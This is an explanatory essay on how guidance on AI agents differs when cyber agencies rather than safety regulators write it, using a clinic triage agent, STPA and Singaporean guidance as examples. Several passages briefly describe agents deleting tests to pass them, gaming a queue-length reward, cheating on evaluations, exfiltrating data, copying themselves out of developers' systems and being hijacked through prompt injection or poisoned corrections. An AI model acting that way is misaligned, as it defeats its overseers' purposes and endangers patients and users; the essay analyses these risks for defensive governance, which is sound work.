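# What changes when cybersecurity agencies rather than safety regulators write AI guidance

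## Who writes AI guidance, and with what powers

Governments publish a lot of advice on how to build and buy artificial intelligence (AI) and what to do when it goes wrong. Consumer, safety and standards bodies write some of it. Much of the rest now comes from national cyber agencies, which defend computer systems and most of which belong to an intelligence service. In May 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued joint guidance on AI systems that act with little supervision. In October three American bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), followed with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses the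 US government's new name for AI, "super intelligence".

Cybersecurity agencies have spent decades studying attackers, such as people who steal data or plant malicious code. An AI system can also do damage without an attacker, by pursuing something its developers and users never intended. People disagree about whether a security approach neglects such systems or deals with them better than a safety regulator would. The answer depends partly on each body's purpose and what it can make companies do.

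### The bodies

| Body | Parent | Mission | Powers over AI companies | Typical product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), UK | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Defend UK computer systems | None specific to AI | Guidelines on secure AI development |
| Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | Defence portfolio | Signals intelligence and cyber operations, defensive and offensive | None specific to AI | Joint guidance with allied agencies |
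| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Communications Security Establishment, the signals intelligence agency | Defend Canadian computer systems | None specific to AI | Advice and threat assessments |
| National Cyber Security Centre, New Zealand (NCSC-NZ) | Government Communications Security Bureau, the signals intelligence agency | Defend New Zealand computer systems | None specific to AI | Advisories, often joint |
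| NSA, US | Department of Defense (now also "Department of War") | Signals intelligence and cybersecurity | None specific to AI | Cybersecurity information sheets |
| CISA, US | Department of Homeland Security | Defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure | None specific to AI | Advisories and lists of exploited flaws |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Oversee the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Demands for documents, model evaluations; the Commission can fine | Codes of practice, guidelines |
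| Federal Trade Commission (FTC), US | Independent agency | Protect consumers and competition | Investigations, lawsuits, binding orders | Complaints and settlements |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), US | Department of Health and Human Services | Keep drugs and medical devices safe and effective | Control over the sale of AI medical devices | Clearances, guidance for manufacturers |
| NIST, US | Department of Commerce | Measurement science and standards | None | Risk and security frameworks |
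| International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Federation of national standards bodies | International standards | None, unless a law or contract adopts a standard | Management and technical standards |
| ETSI, Europe | Independent membership association | Telecommunications and digital standards | None, unless a law or contract adopts a standard | Technical specifications |
| AI Security Institute, UK | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Test advanced models and study their risks | None; companies give access voluntarily | Model evaluations and research |
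| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), US | NIST | Test commercial AI and help to write standards | None; voluntary agreements | Model assessments and draft practices |

No cyber agency in the table has a general power to order an AI company to change or withdraw a model. CISA can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies, and NSA can issue them for the government's national security systems. Australian law lets ASD intervene in a critical infrastructure operator's systems during a serious cyber attack, once a minister has authorised it. To influence AI companies, the agencies mostly rely on their expertise and on government customers who may copy their advice into contracts. All of them except CISA also collect intelligence by breaking into other people's systems, or belong to organisations that do.

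Safety regulators can compel companies to act, but each has power only over particular products or conduct. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The FTC has no special AI statute and relies on the general American ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The FDA decides whether a manufacturer may sell an AI tool as a medical device. If a model breaks out of its developer's test environment, it is not obvious that anyone has deceived a consumer, and the model is not a medical device, so neither American regulator could easily act. The EU AI Office comes closest to having authority over such a case, because the AI Act's duties for the most capable models cover "systemic" risks, including loss of control.

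NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, has a different purpose again. The department's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* page gives the agency's mission as promoting American innovation and industrial competitiveness through measurement science, standards and technology. Good measurement may help protect people, but that is not the stated aim. Standards gain force when others adopt them. In the EU, for example, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement.

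### The terms

Guidance is official advice that is not legally binding, while regulation imposes duties and penalties for breaking them. The ten practices in the October 2026 document are guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA call them voluntary, and a developer who ignores all ten breaks no law by doing so. The AI Act's requirement that developers of general-purpose models keep technical documentation is regulation. The distinction is slightly less clear when a regulator writes the guidance. The FDA's advice on what evidence to submit does not bind manufacturers, but they know the FDA will read the submission.

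An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes actions over many steps with limited supervision, such as an assistant that reads a person's email, books a flight and pays for it. In the October guidance, the three agencies describe agents as usually consisting of at least one generative model, which makes the decisions, and surrounding software, called scaffolding, which connects it to tools.

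A threat model describes what needs protection, who might attack it, and how. For a hospital chatbot, it might list patient records, a data thief, and an uploaded letter containing hidden instructions. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. A small example is a coding agent that is asked to make a program pass its tests and deletes the tests instead.

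Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), distinguishes safety from security with a short test borrowed from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that the surroundings do to the system. Zhao concedes that this is not a complete definition, but it works for a car's perception software. Even without a fault or an intruder, the software can endanger people by performing poorly in some conditions, which is a safety problem. Poisoning its training data or taking it over remotely is a security problem. One kind of problem can turn into the other, as when a cyber attack disables a train's brakes.

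International standards also treat safety and security separately, and ISO publishes both kinds. Its guide on safety (Guide 51, published jointly with the electrotechnical standards body IEC) defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk. Its vocabulary for information security lists confidentiality, integrity and availability as the properties to preserve. Zhao's examples include three ISO standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, ISO/SAE 21434 covers cyber attacks, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has failed, because a function is inadequate or a driver misuses it in a foreseeable way. ISO 21448 is the closest of the three to misalignment, since the hazards it covers can arise without a fault or an attacker.

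Misalignment is hard to classify as either a safety or a security problem, because it involves no attacker but its effects can look exactly like those of a break-in. On the page for its *Super Intelligence Security Center*, NSA describes the subject as "protecting SI systems from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Taken alone, those words would cover an agent that misbehaves unprompted. But NSA then explains them as protection from digital attacks, thefts and damage, with confidentiality, integrity and availability as the goal, which excludes most of what the broad wording had let in.

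Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, much as German uses *Sicherheit* and Spanish uses *seguridad*. Zhao thinks this causes mistakes. Suppose a manufacturer argues that its self-driving car has a remedy for every hazard it has identified. An attacker who gets past the signature check on software updates could change how the car perceives the road, and so defeat the whole argument. Reviewers who see this described as an "*anquan* problem" may ask only for a more thorough list of hazards and never request a threat model. Zhao would keep the official names of laws and standards but use another word, *anbao*, for security in technical writing. Zhao argues from examples and does not count reviews that went wrong in this way.

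Policy texts that share the English word "safety" can also mean different things by it. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) examined policy texts from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. They scored pairs of words by how often they appeared within 15 words of each other, compared with how often they would by chance. "Safety" was most strongly associated with "health" in the EU texts (0.517) and with "robustness" in the American texts (0.383). In the Chinese texts, *anquan* was most strongly associated with "stability" (0.242). Product certification procedures were at the centre of the EU word network, and Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, while American policy treats it as a system to optimise.

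Their numbers have two limitations. The American corpus includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so part of it reflects a policy no longer in force. And a count of *anquan* can't separate safety from security, because the word means both. Still, the European result fits the powers in the table, because the AI Office belongs to a system that decides what may enter a market.

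### The American "super intelligence" names

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Executive Order 14434 tells federal departments to use "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The White House said the new term better captures the technology's promise and growing capabilities, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

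The order defines "Super Intelligence" (SI) through the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. This includes film recommenders, whereas "superintelligence" in ordinary technical use means a hypothetical intellect far beyond human ability. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, told its clients that the order changes federal terminology but not the scope of existing law, although it also starts work on a new statutory definition. Wiley also warned that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards and state laws. California's governor has already ordered state agencies to keep the term "AI". Giella found both terms on the websites of several federal departments.

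By mid-October, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside NIST, had become CAISSI, and NSA's AI Security Center had become the Super Intelligence Security Center. Neither body's job visibly changed. The U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* reported that when General Paul Nakasone, then NSA's director, announced the centre in 2023, its purpose was to promote the secure adoption of AI across the national security enterprise and the defence industry. The centre's current page gives almost the same purpose, with "SI" in place of "AI".

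NIST's centre had changed in substance more than a year earlier. Until June 2025 it was the US AI Safety Institute, whose stated remit ranged from national security to public safety and individual rights. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then announced that it would become CAISI, which would stay within NIST and serve as industry's main point of contact in the government, according to NIST (2025). The research group SSTI noted at the time that the centre's priorities had changed along with its name. The 2025 list of priorities that SSTI reproduced begins with guidelines for the security of AI systems, help for industry with voluntary standards, and voluntary agreements with developers.

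NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists those tasks in nearly the same words as part of the centre's remit. The centre also runs unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It compares American systems with those of adversaries and looks for back doors in the adversaries' systems. It recently assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its last task, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", puts it very far from the role of a safety regulator.

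Misalignment is not named in the centre's remit, but the centre works on it anyway. Its research blog covers AI agents that cheat on evaluations, and the centre is the part of NIST that co-wrote the October guidance on agents that "do not act as intended or authorized". NSA's centre, which refers to adversaries throughout its page, co-wrote the same document. The written mandates of these bodies are therefore an imperfect guide to what they publish.

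### Voluntary advice with several authors

American guidance is voluntary by policy as well as by law. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rejected "overly burdensome regulation" and said in the same opening section that advanced AI raises new national security considerations. The order told agencies to strengthen cyber defences with AI and to coordinate with private industry (Pompilio, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026). On the day of the renaming, the vice president again praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). A government that declines to regulate AI but regards it as a security matter will naturally turn to advisory bodies with security expertise. In October Trump added a "Super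 Intelligence Force" headed by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026).

Cyber agencies often write with standards bodies, and the October guidance shows how much the two borrow from each other. Its cover carries a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a colour code that security teams use to show how far a document may circulate. Its practices build on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and guidelines for responding to cyber incidents. Its subject is the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions in breach of its operator's limits without being directed to by the operator or an adversary. In its press release, NSA (2026) gave examples familiar to network defenders, such as agents that move sensitive data to unauthorised systems or exploit flaws to gain access. Similarly, in Britain,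 a government code of practice on the cyber security of AI, prepared with the NCSC's help, became the basis of an ETSI technical specification.

NIST also groups cybersecurity and safety together in its own catalogue. Workshop slides from NIST (2026) list its "cybersecurity-focused work on AI", and the first item is the AI Risk Management Framework, which concerns risks to individuals, organisations and society. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning appears a few lines below.

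Standards bodies tend to publish drafts and invite objections. NIST, for example, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help an AI system gives a person with a task. Cyber agencies more often release a finished text and revise it later. The October guidance came out as version 1.0.

NIST had held a workshop on AI incidents that May, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and elsewhere. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) bulletin announced the resulting report in November. The report covers cyber attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The bulletin came from NIST's cybersecurity and privacy programme and lists, among other future work, an update to the agency's standard guidelines for responding to cyber incidents. That update could add failures that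 involve no attacker to a manual that security teams already use.

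## How a threat model differs from a hazard analysis

Security teams usually use a threat model, which starts from attackers, so they may not look for failures that happen without one, or prepare for them. Safety engineers use a hazard analysis, which starts from a harm and works back to its causes, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

To compare a threat model with a hazard analysis, suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to triage patients' messages. The agent reads each message, looks up the sender's medical record, marks the message as urgent or routine, and answers simple questions itself. Two nurses supervise it and correct its mistakes. An outside company hosts the language model, and the clinic uses the nurses' corrections to retrain the agent from time to time.

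### The threat model

A threat model begins with assets, meaning whatever is worth protecting. The clinic's assets include its patient records, the agent's instructions and passwords, the nurses' corrections, and the message service. The threat model then lists possible adversaries, such as a criminal who wants to sell the records, an extortion gang, or a curious employee.

The security team then traces the routes each adversary could take. A thief could trick a nurse into giving up a password. Someone could use prompt injection, which means sending the agent a message with hidden instructions, to make it reveal another patient's record. A person with access to the corrections could poison them so that the next version of the agent misjudges messages. For each route, the team picks controls, such as stricter logins or a limit on who can edit the corrections. A common control is least privilege,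 the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. Under that rule, the agent could open only the record of the patient whose message it is handling.

In a threat model, the team judges possible damage by three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data, integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the system without authority, and availability means that the system works when people need it. Britain's Government Security Group, in *Performing a security risk assessment*, has teams rate their assets and model the threats before they evaluate the risks.

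*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) reduces a security problem to an asset, an intentional adversary and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. On this view, a weakness in the triage agent that nobody would ever exploit is not a security problem, even if it harms many patients.

In November 2023, the British NCSC and the American CISA applied this approach to AI in NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Twenty-three organisations endorsed the document, according to CISA (2023), and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the contributors. It covers all types of machine learning, from design and development through release and daily operation.

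According to the summary, a system built this way should function as intended, be available when needed, and not reveal sensitive data to unauthorised parties. The last two aims are availability and confidentiality. "Function as intended" covers more than integrity, because a triage agent that overlooks heart attacks is not functioning as intended even if nobody has tampered with it.

Most of the document is narrower than that aim. Its introduction presents unintended behaviour as something attackers cause, for example through prompt injection or poisoned training data. NCSC tells developers to run security evaluations before release and describes other tests as "out of scope for these guidelines, such as safety or fairness". Developers are still meant to run those tests, but they have to look elsewhere for instructions. The agencies call cyber security a "necessary precondition" for safety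 and fairness, which leaves open what else those require.

The guidelines partly cover failures without an attacker. The step on threat modelling includes the effects on users and wider society if a component "is compromised or behaves unexpectedly". They also recommend that developers restrict the actions an AI component can trigger, add fail-safes where necessary, and watch for natural drift in the data. The clinic could use all of these measures against a mistake the agent makes without being attacked. But for finding threats, the notes refer to a general page on threat modelling and to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Neither is a method for discovering how an agent might go wrong by itself.

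### The hazard analysis

The clinic's hazard analysis would begin with harms to people. A patient having a heart attack might wait until morning for a reply, or someone might take the wrong dose on the agent's advice. The safety team would then list everyone exposed to each harm, including people who never use the agent, such as a child whose parent writes to the clinic.

The causes on the list can be ordinary. The model might misread a badly spelled message, or a tired nurse might approve its answer without reading it. The team also lists foreseeable misuse, meaning uses the designers did not intend but could have predicted. For example, patients will sometimes message about an emergency when they should telephone, and a short-staffed clinic may leave the agent unsupervised overnight.

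For each harm, the team estimates the likelihood and severity, then looks for ways to reduce them. Someone has to decide whether the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is acceptable.

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Zhao notes that ISO's guide on safety uses the same combination. The Act's article on risk management for high-risk systems closely follows the steps of a hazard analysis. Providers must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and reduce the risks until what remains is acceptable. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so an agent like the clinic's might well fall under these rules.

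The American counterpart, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is voluntary. Its opening chapter, *Framing Risk*, also measures risk by combining likelihood with the size of the harm. The chapter's list of who can suffer harm runs from individuals to "society, the environment, and the planet".

Several passages in that chapter would also suit a clinical setting. NIST warns that people may assume an AI system works well in all settings and may think it more objective than a human. It advises organisations to account for harms that affect sub-groups differently and for harms to people who are not users. It also wants providers to document the residual risk so that users know what they are accepting. If severe harms are already occurring, NIST says development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk. The chapter also includes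 confidentiality, integrity and availability, as one group of concerns that AI shares with other software.

NIST is now revising the framework. It reports that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The advice on sub-groups in the opening chapter uses none of those words, so it may stay, but it is close to the subjects the White House wants removed.

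### What each method finds at the clinic

The table shows what the two teams would probably write down if they worked separately.

| Finding | In the threat model? | In the hazard analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief logs in with a nurse's stolen password | Yes | No, though the loss of privacy may appear as a harm |
| Someone poisons the corrections used for retraining | Yes | No |
| The agent can open every patient's record | Yes, because a thief could exploit it | Yes, because the agent could send out the wrong record by mistake |
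| The message service stops working | Yes, through extortion or sabotage | Yes, because nobody sees urgent messages |
| A patient exaggerates symptoms to be seen sooner | Only if the team counts the patient as an adversary | Yes, as foreseeable misuse |
| The agent gives worse advice to patients writing in a second language | No | Yes |
| The nurses come to rely on the agent and stop checking it | No | Yes |

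A thorough team using either method might catch more than this. NIST's framework includes security, for instance, so a clinic that followed all of it would eventually consider the stolen password. Many organisations will have neither list in full. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) says that practitioners who build products with machine learning seldom try to anticipate hazards before they occur.

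Some invented figures illustrate the harm that could result from the problems left out of the threat model. Suppose the clinic receives 1,000 urgent messages a year, 100 of them from patients writing in a second language. The agent wrongly marks 20 of the 1,000 as routine, an error rate of 2%. Eight of those errors fall on the 100 second-language messages (8%) and twelve on the other 900 (1.3%). Patients writing in a second language therefore face six times the error rate of everyone else, a difference that the overall 2% rate doesn't show.

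The nurses check the agent's work and at first catch 80% of its errors, so four urgent messages a year are missed. After months of watching an agent that is nearly always right, they check less carefully and catch only 40%. Twelve urgent messages a year are now missed, although the agent has not changed. Nobody has read a record without authority, tampered with the data or interrupted the service, so judged by confidentiality, integrity and availability alone, the clinic had no failures that year.

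Lin and colleagues give similar examples. A medical AI can be secure against data breaches and still be unsafe because of bias, and they class a user's reliance on mistaken medical advice as a safety problem. They sort cases by intent, treating unintended harm as a safety issue and deliberate attacks as a security issue. The patient who exaggerates symptoms doesn't fit easily into that scheme, because the deception is deliberate but few clinics would call the patient an attacker.

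A hazard analysis has its own weakness in how it estimates likelihood. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 makes the agent reveal another patient's record. Ordinary patients might rarely stumble on it, so a safety team could reasonably call the risk small, but an attacker who finds the phrasing can use it every day. Lin and colleagues make the same point with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental errors, but someone who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum unless doing so requires a secret key.

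The two methods therefore need different evidence. In Zhao's comparison, safety engineers cite failure rates and the share of hazards they have covered, while security engineers cite the attack paths they have blocked and the vulnerabilities they have addressed. The clinic can infer little about next year's attackers from a low error rate on last year's messages, and it learns nothing about second-language patients by keeping intruders out.

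### Who decides what is acceptable

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) argues that safety and security differ in who sets the standard. In computing, a system's owner writes a security policy that divides the system's states into authorised and unauthorised ones, and a breach is any entry into an unauthorised state. Under ISO's definition of safety, by contrast, society's current values determine which risks are tolerable. Singhal mainly criticises the safety frameworks that AI companies write for their own models. On this argument, those frameworks provide security but do not prove safety.

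The clinic example supports much of this. Its policy allows the agent to read the sender's record and set a priority, so an agent that gives messages in a second language too low a priority never enters an unauthorised state. Conversely, if a woman writes that she may have taken her husband's tablets and the agent opens his record to see what they are, it breaks the policy but may prevent a poisoning.

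The claim about who sets the standard is weaker. Clinics can't write their policies freely, because privacy law already determines much about who may read a medical record. Society doesn't always decide how much risk is tolerable, either. NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and where no established guidelines exist, NIST tells organisations to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. A clinic could follow the framework and still conclude that twelve missed emergencies a year are acceptable. Under the AI Act the provider also makes the first judgement, but a public authority can later reject it. In practice, a lot depends on whether anyone can overrule the owner, and voluntary guidance gives nobody that power, whichever kind of agency wrote it.

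An owner can also write safety into a policy. If the clinic requires a nurse to see every message within four hours, a late message becomes a policy breach that ordinary security monitoring can detect. Singhal allows for this, describing the contrasts as analytical and accepting that restrictions on dangerous tools can lower real risk. But the clinic has to know that it needs the rule, and it would probably not have learned this from a threat model, because no adversary benefits from a late reply.

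Singhal also argues that safety work has a stopping point, at least until conditions change, while security work against an adversary who adapts does not. The clinic could compare the number of messages it misses with the number nurses miss when they work alone, and stop improving the agent once it does clearly better. NIST recommends such a human baseline but admits it is difficult to set up, because AI systems do tasks differently from people. There is no comparable baseline for prompt injection, and a defence that stops every attack this year may fail against next year's attacks.

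### A method that needs no attacker

Cyber agencies now recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering technique that can cover both kinds of cause. Its underlying accident model, developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. Older techniques often check a system's parts one by one for any that could break, but a system can cause harm even when every part works as designed. For example, the clinic's agent might correctly mark a message as urgent while the nurses' screen shows only the fifty newest messages and this one is the fifty-first.

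*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the analysis into four steps. In the first, analysts define the purpose of the analysis by naming the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The Finnish research centre VTT explains a hazard as a state of the system that comes before a loss and that designers can eliminate or control. For the clinic, the loss might be avoidable harm to a patient, and the hazard might be an urgent message that no clinician has seen.

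The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs whom. The clinic's managers set rules for the nurses, the nurses supervise the agent, and the agent sorts the queue. Commands run down the diagram, and feedback runs up it through the agent's summaries, the nurses' reports and patients' complaints. A missing line is often informative. For example, if the managers never learn how many errors the nurses catch, they can't tell if the nurses stop checking.

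In the third step, the analysts work out when each command would be unsafe. A controller might fail to give a command, give one it should not, give one at the wrong time, or stop too soon. When a patient has chest pain, it is unsafe for the agent to mark the message as routine, or to mark it as urgent only after the nurses have gone home. It is also unsafe for the nurses to stop checking the routine queue.

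The last step is to explain how each unsafe command could come about. The agent might mark the chest pain as routine for several reasons:

- The model misunderstood an unusual description of the pain.
- An attacker poisoned the corrections used for retraining.
- The message included a forwarded text with hidden instructions.
- The clinic rewarded the agent for keeping the urgent queue short, and it learned to put borderline cases in the routine queue.

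The short-queue case is an example of specification gaming, a form of misalignment in which a system satisfies its objective as written but defeats the objective's purpose. It would have no obvious place in a threat model because no outsider was involved. STPA includes both this case and the poisoned data, since both lead to the same unsafe command.

Once the analysts have found the command, they can constrain it. A simple program outside the agent could send every message that mentions chest pain to a nurse, whatever priority the agent gives it. That works against all four causes, although it would still miss a message from a patient who writes about "a tight band round my ribs".

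Thomas lists human error, flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems among the causes that STPA can uncover, none of which requires an attacker. Guidance from the UN's civil aviation body, ICAO (2024), also describes STPA as a tool for hazard analysis and risk management. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) extends the method to cyber security, and analysts use a variant called STPA-Sec specifically to find commands that an attacker could exploit.

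British security officials took an interest in STPA well before AI agents were in wide use. NCSC's workshop slides, *Safety v Security* (2019), presented it as a way to bring safety and security together. One slide gave the goal as "A Safer World", and a later one changed this to "A Safer and More Secure World" but kept the same techniques. NCSC has since added new techniques to its advice on cyber risk, which tells organisations to look at the whole system as well as its components. The Five Eyes guidance published in May 2026, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), recommends STPA for AI agents "to address safety and security concerns concurrently".

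Researchers have also applied the method to the most serious kinds of misalignment. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses it to look for what could cause humans to lose control of AI. The cases range from a system quickly copying itself out of its developer's computers to human influence gradually declining.

STPA produces scenarios without probabilities, so the clinic would still need error rates to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. It also relies on the analysts to list the commands that matter. A small team could do this in an afternoon for the triage agent, which can do only a few things. An agent that can run any program on a computer has too many possible actions to list, so its analysts would have to group them into broad types and might miss one.

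## What each kind of guidance tells organisations to do

Security and safety advice can be compared fairly directly in Singapore, where two public bodies published guidance on AI agents within a few months of each other. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), a civilian body, defends the country's computer systems. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) regulates telecommunications and media, but it is only partly a safety regulator, because it also promotes the digital industry and wants businesses to adopt agents. Both bodies can enforce rules in their own fields, but their advice on agents is voluntary.

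### Two Singaporean documents on AI agents

CSA opened a consultation on *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) in October 2025, and the official page, dated 17 June 2026, still presents it as a consultation document. It is an addendum to CSA's 2024 guidelines, which left AI safety, fairness and transparency out of scope. But CSA gives a broad reason for the work, saying that users need to trust that AI "functions as originally intended".

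Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched IMDA's framework at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Her ministry called it the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses on deploying agents responsibly in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). In May, after more than 60 companies commented, IMDA issued version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which added material on groups of agents and many more case studies.

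| | CSA's addendum | IMDA's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Help system owners secure AI agents | Explain the risks and good practice, so that organisations can adopt agents with more confidence |
| Intended reader | Owners of AI systems | Organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them |
| Risks | Software flaws, prompt injection and data leaks, plus hallucination and bias in the underlying model | Erroneous, unauthorised or biased actions; data breaches; disruption to connected systems; failures among several agents |
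| Main measures | Threat modelling, tracing of untrusted data, technical controls | Choice of suitable tasks, limits on access, human approval, testing, monitoring, information and training for users |
| Who carries the duty | The system owner | The deploying organisation, with some responsibility for suppliers and users |
| Who is protected | Mainly the organisation, its systems and its data | The organisation, its users, and people affected by the agent's decisions |
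| What an affected outsider can do | Report a security flaw, under the 2024 guidelines | Complain to a contact person, if the outsider is a user of the agent |

The two lists of risks overlap because IMDA borrowed from CSA. IMDA credits CSA's draft for its summary of the weaknesses that agents inherit, which include hallucination and bias as well as prompt injection. It then adds the harms these weaknesses can cause people, such as a wrong medical appointment or an unfair hiring decision.

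IMDA also describes failures that involve no attacker. Two agents might interpret the same request differently and work towards different goals. Pricing agents at rival companies might settle on higher prices without being told to collude. IMDA uses the term "semantic misalignment" for an agent that misinterprets what its user wants. Misalignment in general is broader, because it includes an agent that interprets the request correctly and still pursues something else. But IMDA's category of unauthorised actions covers anything an agent does outside its permitted scope, whatever the reason.

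### Where the advice differs

The two agencies advise organisations to start in different places. For threat modelling, IMDA refers readers to CSA's draft and to a technique called taint tracing. Analysts map every workflow in the system, mark data from untrusted sources as tainted, and follow that data to see what it can reach.

Suppose an agent pays suppliers' invoices. Anyone can email an invoice, so the text is tainted. If the agent stores a summary of the invoice in its memory and later uses it to make a payment, tainted text can affect that payment. By tracing this path, the company learns that it needs a check between the memory and the payment. Taint tracing would not help if the agent misread a genuine invoice from a trusted supplier and paid ten times the amount.

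IMDA wants organisations to first decide whether an agent should do the task at all. The factors that affect how severe any harm would be include how much error the task can tolerate, whether the agent can change data or only read it, and whether its actions can be undone. The factors that affect how likely harm is include the complexity of the task, the agent's autonomy, and its exposure to untrusted data, which makes an attack more likely.

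In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a company that automates business software, replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent. Dayos first scored each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether human review was realistic. About 60% of requests, such as password resets and access requests, went into the lowest tier, where the agent acts once the user confirms. In the middle tier (30%), the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

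Dayos justifies its lowest tier by saying that any mistake there is reversible. A security team would probably object, because intruders often start by persuading a help desk to reset someone's password, and an intruder who gets in for an hour can copy files, which can't be undone. Dayos has a reviewer periodically audit a sample of these actions, but that would come too late. The scoring works well for honest mistakes but not for this kind of attack, so an organisation that followed only IMDA's general factors and skipped the threat model could miss an obvious way for intruders to get in.

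The second big difference is how much attention each kind of guidance gives to the people who approve an agent's actions. Security guidance commonly treats human approval as a safeguard against dangerous actions. IMDA also recommends human approval for irreversible actions, high-stakes decisions and unusual behaviour, but it considers how the approver might fail too. People get tired of alerts and come to trust a system that has usually been right.

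IMDA therefore tells organisations to track how often approvers reject or change what an agent proposes, and how long they take to decide. If a reviewer handles 300 requests a day and rejects one, the agent might be excellent, or the reviewer might be approving requests without checking them. The second explanation is more likely if the average decision takes three seconds and a request takes a minute to read. An organisation could test this by including a few requests that it knows to be wrong.

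IMDA says approval requests should be short and clear about the risk, and that high-risk ones can require a written justification. The Chinese company Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, similarly explains complicated commands in plain language before the user approves them. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent. CodeBuddy can ask for approval again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious.

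The last major difference concerns people outside the organisation. Suppose a recruiter's agent scores a job applicant too low because it misinterprets an unusual career. Under CSA's 2024 guidelines, an organisation should have a process for reporting vulnerabilities, but the applicant has none to report. IMDA tells organisations to disclose that people are dealing with an agent and what it may decide, and to name someone to contact if the agent malfunctions or a user is "dissatisfied with a decision".

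That is more than CSA offers, but still quite weak. IMDA sets no deadline for a reply, and the framework gives the applicant no outside body to appeal to. The contact is also for users of the agent, so someone who never dealt with it might not qualify. The text of the EU's AI Act goes further by letting anyone who suspects a breach complain to a public authority and giving people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to an explanation.

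### Where the advice agrees

CSA and IMDA largely agree on how to limit agents. IMDA refers readers to CSA's draft for a longer list of technical controls than its own. The two also worked together on advice about OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that launched with few security controls. IMDA's case study, which draws on CSA's experience with the software, recommends using several agents with narrow roles instead of one with unrestricted access, requiring human approval, and keeping logs that show which agent did what.

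IMDA prefers enforcing an agent's limits in the surrounding software to stating them in a prompt. An organisation that doesn't want an agent to use a tool should block the tool, because the agent may ignore or lose track of an instruction. A security agency would give the same advice about an employee's access to a database.

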